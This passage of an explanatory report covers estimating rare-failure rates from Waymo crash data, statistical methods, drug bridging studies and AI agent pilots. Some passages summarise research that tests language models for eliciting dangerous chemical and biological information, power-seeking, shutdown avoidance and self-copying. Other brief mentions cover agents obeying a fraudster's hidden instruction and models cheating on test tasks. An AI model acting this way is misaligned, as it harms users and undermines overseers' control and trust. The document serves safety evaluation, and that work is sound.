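Over all 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Chance cannot plausibly explain either result. Even at the upper bound for three events, the reduction in serious crashes is about 86 per cent.

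However, the pooled result covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also averages across many software versions. Waymo acknowledges that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and the newest version always has the least data.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Chance produces exceptions most easily in cities with relatively few miles, but a real local problem could look the same.

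### Deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

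The distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo had almost reached it by the end of June 2026 and, at more than 4 million miles a week, would have passed it in July. But Waymo accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so the public took part in a test that Kalra and Paddock had hoped would be finished beforehand.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low to judge them. It includes them among serious crashes, and its published rates imply three of those in total, so at most three of the crashes in its analysis were fatal. The number for the whole fleet could be higher, since the analysis leaves out freeways and crashes that a Waymo may have contributed to without touching anyone. Waymo also cannot classify a crash without the police report.

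The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with three, to about 711 million. The national death rate is also a questionable benchmark for city streets, where traffic is slower. Waymo advises against using national averages.

Waymo has also tried to learn about deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but it provides much less evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because records of human crashes don't contain them.

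### Milder events as a proxy

If serious harms are too rare to count, a developer can count milder, more frequent events. Road engineers use *near misses*, which they often measure by time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Thousands of near misses may occur for every serious crash, so a developer can measure their rate quickly with a small fleet.

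It is difficult to convert a rate of near misses into a rate of crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) finds no agreed threshold at which a short time to collision becomes dangerous, and notes that countless encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely. It describes such measures as reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating the absolute risk of a crash.

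Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes can give a badly wrong answer, as Waymo's figures show. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would include ten serious ones. It had three, and chance would produce three or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. The difference probably comes from the kinds of crash that remain. Waymo has nearly eliminated injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15, where 404 were expected) but has only halved rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes tend to be less severe, and they make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human ones.

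The error here was in Waymo's favour, but it could as easily go the other way. Mild failures are a useful proxy for severe ones only if both have the same cause. An agent might, for example, often misread invoices by a few dollars and very rarely obey a fraudster's hidden instruction to empty an account. If the developer fixes the misreadings, the number of small errors will fall steeply, but the risk of a catastrophic one will not change.

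A more careful version breaks the harm into steps and measures each one. Betschinske and colleagues describe this for automatic emergency braking, where a needless stop happens when the system predicts a collision that would not happen and then brakes. False predictions are more common than needless stops, so engineers can measure their rate sooner and multiply it by the share that lead to braking to estimate the rate of needless stops. But that share may change with the software, and there is no established way to adjust a figure from an older system.

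For an agent, the steps might be proposing a payment to the wrong account and having a clerk approve it. If the agent proposes one wrong payment in 1,000 and clerks miss one in 100 of those, one payment in 100,000 will go to the wrong account. Confirming such a low rate directly would take about 300,000 payments without an error. Measuring the two steps separately takes far fewer payments, and the developer can test the clerks by planting wrong payments among the real ones. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, because clerks who catch every obvious error may still approve a plausible one.

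### Starting from what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian methods also use existing knowledge about the rate, which they represent as a probability distribution called a *prior* and update with the results. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues set the average of their prior to the old agent's risk and judged it 95 per cent likely that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound was 0.11 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent from the rule of three.

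Nearly all of that improvement comes from the prior. Winkler and colleagues also tried several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, and the bound ranged from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. The prior has an unusually large influence on the bound when no events have been observed.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* leaves less room for wishful priors. Engineers state only the prior knowledge they can defend. The analyst then updates every prior consistent with that statement using the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains.

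A simple case shows how this works. A developer wants to show that an agent fails in fewer than one task in 10,000 (call this rate b). Before the pilot, engineers have confidence θ that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 (call this rate ε), and claim nothing more. The most pessimistic prior puts all of the confidence θ at exactly ε and all of the remaining doubt just above b. After n clean tasks, the probability that the agent meets the target is at least

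θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)]

Engineers who begin 90 per cent confident need about 8,300 clean tasks to reach 95 per cent, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If they begin only 50 per cent confident, they need about 32,700, which is more than the rule of three requires.

So the method is only as reliable as the evidence behind the 90 per cent. A long record with an earlier version of the agent on the same tasks might justify that figure, but the confidence of the agent's developers, who have a commercial interest in a high number, does not. Betschinske and colleagues rate the threats to validity in Bayesian testing from slight to serious. A regulator could reasonably ask for the evidence behind θ before looking at the pilot.

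Using a cautious figure at every step can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder. A realistic estimate of that rate nearly tripled her chance, to 5.3 per cent. A developer who uses an upper bound for the clerks' error rate as the baseline for an agent makes the same mistake, because it overstates how often the clerks err and makes the agent look better than it should.

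### Extrapolating from the worst test results

The remaining method uses how close a system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to language models, which suit it because a developer can run the same request repeatedly. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. The share of responses that show the bad behaviour is the request's *elicitation probability*. This probability can reveal a risk even when running every test request once produces no bad behaviour.

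Jones and colleagues then examine how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. They take the ten highest probabilities in a test set, convert each probability p to a score of −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.67, or a probability of one in 460. The worst in 100,000 should have a probability of about one in 60, even though the behaviour looked practically impossible in testing.

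Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 72 per cent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

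They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked it multiple-choice questions under different *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts matter most for questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, and on those the average error was 0.14, only a little better than the simpler method's 0.18.

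The forecasts are off by a factor of 50 on average, which is too inaccurate to justify opening a gate on their own. They are more useful as a warning, since a developer who sees a steep line can stop and look for the cause before anyone is harmed. The tests covered expansions of up to a thousandfold, but a pilot of 1,000 tasks may precede a release of billions, an expansion of more than a millionfold.

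The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but attackers adapt and users find new uses for a successful product. Agents are harder to test because one task may contain hundreds of actions, and a developer cannot easily rerun it from the start with the same emails, web pages and account balances. A multiple-choice answer about self-preservation is also weak evidence of what an agent with real permissions would do.

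Traffic researchers extrapolate from near misses to crashes in a similar way. Li and colleagues object that the results rest on strong assumptions about the most extreme events, and that these assumptions are hard to verify because so few such events have occurred. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing, including extreme values and Bayesian statistics, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

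### When failures come in clusters

All of these calculations depend on how many separate chances to fail a system has had. On 16 November 2026, an oncoming car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so this one collision could add two serious crashes to a total that stood at three in June, and the Poisson calculation would treat them as independent.

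Clustering is a bigger problem for agents, because tasks for the same customer share files, settings and instructions. If a pilot runs 100,000 tasks spread evenly over 100 firms with no serious failures, and every task is an independent trial, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 100,000 tasks. But suppose the worst failure happens only in firms that keep customer records in a certain old database, and happens there almost every day. The pilot has then tested 100 firms, so up to 3 per cent of firms could have the problem, and running another million tasks at the same 100 would not lower that figure.

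Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information, by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of tasks per firm, and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a firm, from 0 (no more similar than outcomes from different firms) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 tasks per firm and a ρ of 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 100,000 tasks carry about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. The rough upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 33,000 to one in 3,000.

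Failures can also cluster in time. Zhao and colleagues caution that the failure rate may not stay constant, and miles may not be independent, when developers update the software or the surroundings change. A million tasks completed before an update are only indirect evidence about the updated version.

A developer cannot measure ρ from a pilot that had no failures, so it is safest to calculate the bound twice, once by tasks and once by customers. If the two bounds are far apart, the developer will usually learn more by adding customers than by adding tasks. Spreading 100,000 tasks over 1,000 firms instead of 100 would lower the customer bound from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but it would also expose ten times as many firms to the agent's errors.

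## Setting a baseline and carrying evidence to a new market

A failure rate is hard to judge without knowing the rate it would replace. An agent that sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account is better than clerks who do so once in 1,000 but worse than clerks who do so once in 100,000. Researchers on driverless cars have worked on this problem for years, and how they build the baseline can change the answer considerably.

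### Building a human benchmark

The basic comparison requires crash and mileage totals for both the driverless fleet and human drivers, but the two crash counts measure different things. A federal order has required operators of driverless cars to report even trivial contact, although the regulator raised the threshold in June 2025. In 41 per cent of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's velocity by less than 1 mph. Human crash data come from police reports, which omit most minor bumps.

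Waymo therefore compares outcomes that mean roughly the same thing in both sets of data, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles. Towing is a poor outcome to compare because fleet operators tow a car that cannot drive itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 federal reports in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

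The next adjustment is for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Dividing the police count by 0.68 to correct for this raises the human rate by 47 per cent. Across Waymo's five areas, the correction raises the benchmark from about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo gives no margin of error for the correction, which combines several sources, and acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those benchmarks are probably too low, which would make Waymo's reductions look smaller than they are.

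Waymo also excludes freeway driving and commercial vehicles from the human data. Human drivers have fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026, mostly reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*). Including freeway miles would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where the taxis operate.

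Finally, Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. It divides the city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by its own share of miles there:

B = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

The benchmark, B, is the average of the human crash rates in each area, r, weighted by the share of the fleet's miles driven there, s. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight downtown, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs and the rest downtown. Their overall rate is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs has a benchmark of 6.2. If the fleet has five crashes per million miles, its crash rate is higher than the city's overall human rate but lower than the rate expected of human drivers on the same streets.

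Time of day has a similar effect. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates are two to six times the average, but people do only 1.5 per cent of their driving then, while Waymo's fleet does about four times that share. Waymo's main benchmark doesn't adjust for this difference, because official mileage figures are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks by hour and day. Using time-matched benchmarks, Waymo calculated that it had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 53 per cent of that reduction.

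### How a changing mix of cities misleads

Waymo's human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Because the gap is so wide, a fleet's overall crash rate depends heavily on how it divides its miles between the two areas.

A fleet that is 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers in both places, and does 80 per cent of its driving in Phoenix, would have about 3.5 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers who split their miles equally between the two places would have 4.3. Someone who compared those overall rates would conclude that the fleet was about 20 per cent safer.

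Changes in where a fleet drives can also distort comparisons over time. If a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers moves from an equal split to 80 per cent Phoenix, its crash rate will fall by a third even though its driving has not improved. Expanding into San Francisco would make its driving appear to get worse. Recalculating the benchmark for each period, with each city's human rate weighted by the fleet's miles there, corrects for this. Waymo's overall figure of 3.77 is an average of this kind.

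A national average would be an even worse baseline. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so using it would make a mediocre fleet look excellent in Boston and a good fleet look dangerous in Memphis.

### Observed and expected cases after vaccination

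Vaccine researchers use the same logic in an *observed-to-expected* comparison. They multiply the background rate of an illness, meaning how often it occurs without the vaccine, by the total time during which vaccinated people could have developed it. The result is the number of cases to expect if the vaccine has no effect on the illness.

Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, affects roughly one or two people per 100,000 each year. If researchers follow 10 million vaccinated people for six weeks, or about 1.15 million person-years, they would expect between 12 and 23 cases by coincidence. Twenty cases would look alarming if they expected 12 but ordinary if they expected 23, so they try to match the background rate to the age, sex and country of the people vaccinated. Waymo similarly matches its benchmark to the streets where its cars drive.

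When human drivers fail to report crashes, the human crash rate looks too low, which makes the driverless car look worse than it is. Unreported illnesses after vaccination have the opposite effect, because they lower the observed count and make the vaccine look safer than it is. A low ratio of observed to expected illnesses is therefore weak reassurance when it is based on voluntary reports from doctors and patients.

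### Disputes over Waymo's benchmark

To help researchers agree on rules for comparing crash records after deployment, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) set out fifteen recommendations in *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). They ask researchers to match definitions and driving conditions, report uncertainty, describe the fleet precisely and be cautious about inferring serious crashes from minor ones. Where the right choice is unclear, they recommend the assumption less favourable to the automated system.

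The checklist also covers a basic counting mistake, which is to confuse crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with the rate of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second rate is the right comparison for a fleet.

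The checklist's lead author works at Waymo, and Waymo assessed its own compliance with it, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the insurer-funded IIHS study that found 68 per cent fewer crashes, provides one. It allows for unreported human crashes by lowering the driverless count instead of raising the human count. The researchers read the reports of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and well-known brands. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22 per cent.

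The two methods give nearly the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 81 per cent from IIHS and 82 per cent from Waymo, but their crash rates for human drivers differ widely in some cities. The table excludes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to make the comparison easier.

| Area | Waymo's human injury-crash benchmark | The same without the 32% correction | Human rate in the IIHS study |
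|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The correction explains almost the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but little of it in San Francisco. IIHS used crashes and miles from the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the denser streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's benchmark suits its cars better, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on the weighting. The reduction in injury crashes there is 76 per cent with the IIHS figures and 90 per cent with Waymo's.

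IIHS found that Waymo's rate for crashes of all severities in San Francisco was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The IIHS data fit that explanation. Injury crashes make up 53 per cent of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29 per cent in Phoenix, as we would expect if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that result is based on only two Waymo crashes in roughly 560,000 miles.

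Another objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. About half the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside. In Jang's data, which cover several companies, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable human ones. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle have also fallen by 82 per cent. This is strong evidence that serious impacts happen less often, but empty cars may still account for part of the reduction in injuries. IIHS and Waymo both note that having fewer people at risk is arguably a benefit.

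Other critics think the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues themselves say that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a deployment "safe". According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, would use as the baseline a "careful and competent" driver who slows down when conditions call for it. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as the standard in some simulations, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

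The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent now, while a careful driver is a better comparison for deciding whether a particular crash shows a defect. Neither comparison covers dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

CleanTechnica argues that Waymo should compare its cars with new human-driven ones, which have better safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made that comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than those for recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars makes little difference to the comparison.

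Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Bloomberg, 2026) concluded that we do not know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way 80 to 90 per cent less often on a wide range of measures. It also complained that sceptics cite mistakes only a machine would make but do not count the human mistakes the machine avoids. The independent IIHS result supports the reply for injury crashes on city streets. Zipper's doubt is more reasonable for deaths, freeways and other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage.

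### Why AI agents usually lack a baseline

In other fields, the evidence is much thinner. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often treat records collected for monitoring as if they could rank AI systems. They describe four ways this goes wrong. The recorded event may be a poor measure of safety, the amount of use may be unknown, the conditions may differ, or the operator may control what gets recorded.

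The most obvious problem for agents is that the amount of use is unknown. Public incident databases list failures but not the number of tasks completed without one. If one agent has 40 reported failures and another has ten, the first is safer if it has done ten times as many similar tasks. Usually only the developer knows how many tasks an agent has done, and even the developer may not know how many involved money or confidential files.

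Outsiders can sometimes do without this denominator. Jang compared how often automated cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind, using the second count as a rough measure of time on the road. Automated cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind, compared with once for human drivers. A similar measure for an invoice agent would be the number of errors it introduced for every error suppliers had already made. Such a ratio can mislead if the agent also changes how often the comparison events occur. For example, a car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind.

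A human baseline is just as hard to find, because clerical errors have no equivalent of a police report and a firm's records contain only the mistakes someone noticed. Suppose clerks processing 10,000 invoices make ten errors and the firm notices four. An agent processing the same invoices makes six, and closer checking finds them all. The agent made 40 per cent fewer errors than the clerks, but the firm's records show it making 50 per cent more.

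To compare error rates fairly, a company can have the same auditors check a random sample of the agent's and the clerks' invoices without knowing who processed each one. It can also assign each incoming invoice at random to a clerk or the agent. Both then receive the same mix of easy and difficult work, so the comparison needs no reweighting. Random assignment also prevents a problem in informal pilots, where the agent takes the simple invoices and the clerks' error rate rises because only the hard ones remain. A taxi company cannot so easily assign journeys at random between self-driving cars and human drivers.

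Some agent tasks, such as reading 10,000 contracts overnight, have no human baseline for comparison, so a developer has to set an absolute limit on the harm it will accept.

### Combining a local record with the pooled one

Even a good baseline leaves a company with a difficulty when it opens a new market, because it has a long record elsewhere and almost none locally. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later. Insurers have faced the same difficulty for decades, and they handle it with *credibility theory*, which blends the local and pooled records:

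estimated rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × pooled rate

Z = w / (w + K)

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1, and w is the market's own exposure. K is the amount of exposure at which the local and pooled records count equally. Actuaries calculate K by dividing the random variation within markets by the real variation between them. The more alike the markets are, the larger K is, and the longer a new market can rely on the pooled record.

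Jang (2026) applied this method to Waymo in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, using data on 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The data include minor crashes and crashes that were someone else's fault, so the rates are much higher than Waymo's injury rates.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
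|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Even the Phoenix fleet drove fewer miles than that in the period, so the estimate for Phoenix is slightly closer to the pooled rate of 5.59 than to Phoenix's own rate. Austin's rate of 10.15 shrinks almost to the pooled rate.

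These weights look too low for cities with so many crashes. With 134 crashes, chance alone would typically move Phoenix's rate by about 9 per cent. Jang measured random variation from differences between quarters and software versions within each city, which include much more than chance. A simplified formula in the same study allows only for chance in the counts. Combined with the study's estimate of how much cities differ, it gives weights above 0.9 for all four. The right weights depend on whether a bad quarter in Phoenix was noise or a real change, and the data cannot show which.

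Austin's high rate may also be partly due to underestimated mileage. Jang had no mileage by city for the period, so the analysis split the total in proportion to each city's share of all Waymo's miles through the end of 2025. Austin's mileage was growing quickly, so this method assigned it too few miles. Judging by Waymo's later totals, its Austin cars drove about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than Jang assigned to the whole eleven months.

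### Predicting a city before its first mile

Ordinary credibility theory pulls every city's estimate towards the same average. Jang's fuller model estimates a new city's risk by giving more weight to data from the cities it resembles. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 small hexagons and describes each by its roads, junctions, population and past fatal crashes. A neural network then places hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging the hexagons gives a similarity score for each pair of cities, with a maximum of 1. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, while Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix.

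The model uses these scores to predict a crash rate for a city where Waymo has no record, then updates the prediction as Waymo drives more miles there. Jang calculated how the prediction would change after a first million miles with no crashes, one crash or three.

| New city | Closest city (similarity) | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% range | Prediction after 0, 1 or 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
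| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 0.30, 0.75 or 2.13 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55, 0.99 or 2.19 |
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65, 0.96 or 1.76 |

The first million miles in each city change Miami's prediction most, because it is the least certain, and Denver's least, because its range is the narrowest.

The predictions are implausibly low. The lowest rate in any of the four existing cities is 2.9, and there is no apparent reason for Waymo to crash less than half as often in Boston as in Phoenix. The likely cause is that the formula for new cities omits the software version, although the model estimates that the version involved in almost all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Restoring that factor would raise the predictions to roughly four for Miami, seven for Boston and six for Denver, within the range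 of the existing cities. An insurer that used the published numbers would charge far too little. At the pooled rate, Waymo would have five or six crashes in its first million miles in a new city, more than in Jang's worst scenario.

Jang also predicted each of the four cities from the other three to test whether the similarity scores help. Applying a single pooled rate to every city did very badly. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better, but using the learned similarity scores brought no detectable improvement. The model that used them did slightly worse than one that treated all cities as equally alike.

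Four cities are too few to establish whether the similarity scores beat a simpler measure of distance. In simulations where the scores were correct by design, Jang found that it would take about twelve cities to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they do. Waymo now serves more than twelve cities, but its safety analysis gives mileage for only five areas. Until Waymo publishes more data, a claim that one city's record applies to another because the two are similar rests mostly on judgement.

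### Bridging studies for drugs

Drug regulators face the same question when a company tests a medicine in one part of the world and wants to sell it in another. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and drug makers, addressed it in a 1998 guideline, E5. Under E5, a regulator can accept foreign trials without making the company repeat them all. The company first considers whether differences in genes, body weight, diet or medical practice could alter the drug's effects. If they might, the regulator can ask for a *bridging study*, a smaller trial in the new population to check whether the foreign results apply there.

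A bridging study often measures something faster than the final outcome, such as the amount of drug in the blood. At the same dose, blood levels of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin are about twice as high in Asian patients as in white patients, and its American label recommends a lower starting dose for Asian patients. Researchers could find that difference with a small group, without waiting for side effects.

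Rare harms are much harder to detect in a bridging study. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction. According to its American label, this affects one to six in 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations and about ten times as many in some Asian countries. A gene variant common in parts of Asia explains much of the difference. Even at the higher risk, a bridging study of 300 people would average 0.3 to 1.8 cases, so it could easily miss the problem unless researchers already suspected the gene.

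A later guideline, E17 (2017), favours testing in several regions at once. Companies run one trial under a single protocol, combine the results and look for regions that differ. E17 does not require a statistically significant result from each region alone, which would make most trials too large to run. Testing regions together, rather than opening markets in sequence, shows researchers early how much the markets vary, which they need to know to estimate K.

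Both approaches suit AI agents. A developer could run its first pilot at several very different firms, using the same tasks and definitions of failure, and then run a short bridging study at each new customer. Suppose clerks at existing customers reject 2 per cent of the payments an agent proposes. The developer should then expect about ten rejections among the agent's first 500 proposals at a new firm. If there are 16 or more, it should doubt that the earlier record applies and look for the cause. If there are about ten, it can rely on that record for common errors, but it still knows little about rare failures that depend on something peculiar to the new firm.

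### When an update makes old evidence expire

An agent's software may change every few weeks, whereas a pill keeps the same active ingredient from the trial to the pharmacy. An agent's safety record can therefore lose its value as evidence even if the market stays the same.

In Jang's model, software version appears to matter more than city. The estimated spread on a logarithmic scale is 1.02 between versions and 0.38 between cities, so a typical version would differ from the average by a factor of about 2.8, and a typical city by a factor of about 1.5.

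The evidence for the version figure is very weak. The data contain only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99 per cent of the crashes. Waymo does not publish mileage by version, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for each. The model implies that the main version crashes about 14 times as often per mile as one of the rare ones. It is more likely that the miles were divided incorrectly between versions than that their driving differs so much. A version label can also cover many smaller updates. The result is a good reason to ask Waymo for mileage by version, but it does not show that updates matter more than cities.

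If versions of an agent did differ widely, the credibility formula would give the older record little weight after a few thousand tasks with a new version. Each version can be treated as a separate market, assuming an average failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks across versions. If the rates of different versions typically vary by 20 per cent, K is 25,000 tasks. After 5,000 tasks with a new version, its own record has a weight of only 0.17, so the estimate still depends mostly on the older record. If the rates typically vary by 100 per cent, K falls to 1,000 tasks, and the new record has a weight of 0.83 after the same 5,000 tasks. The older record would also predict the new version's failure rate poorly at launch, when the developer has no other evidence.

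Replacing the underlying model could change an agent's behaviour even more. For example, one model might cheat in 8 per cent of runs on a set of test tasks, and another in 60 per cent of runs on the same tasks.

If the company built its agent on the first model and later switched to the second, the agent could behave very differently even with the same customers, tools and instructions. The company could not use a cheating rate in tests to predict how often the agent will cheat on ordinary office work. But with a gap that wide, it should not carry the old safety record over to the new model. It can find out whether such a gap exists only by testing the new model before the switch.

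Some evidence gathered with the old model still applies to a new one. If a bank blocks every payment above $500, a new model cannot remove that limit, and the record of how reliably the block works is still valid. Evidence about the clerks who approve payments applies less well, because a new model may make mistakes they have never seen. Evidence about the old model's own choices applies least, but a developer can rebuild some of it quickly by giving both models the same saved tasks and comparing the actions they propose before any take effect.

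## Collecting reports and detecting signals

To compare a system's record with a baseline, someone has to count the harms. A taxi company can download the data from a crashed car. Drug companies depend much more on reports from patients and doctors, who may not connect an illness with a drug or may not report it. An AI agent can also harm people who never find out that an agent was involved.

### From a patient to a database

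Suppose a woman taking semaglutide wakes up with blurred vision in one eye. A regulator will learn of it only if she or her doctor suspects the drug and takes the time to report it. A *spontaneous report* like this is a report of suspected harm that a user, clinician or company sends in, rather than one that researchers gather in a planned study. It needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, not proof that the drug was the cause.

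In the United States, she can report to the FDA directly or tell the manufacturer, which has 15 days to pass on any serious reaction that the label does not mention. Staff then match her description to a term in a standard medical dictionary, so that software can count her report with others that describe the same reaction in different words. But if they file half the reports of NAION under "optic neuropathy" and half under "blindness", each count may look too small to matter.

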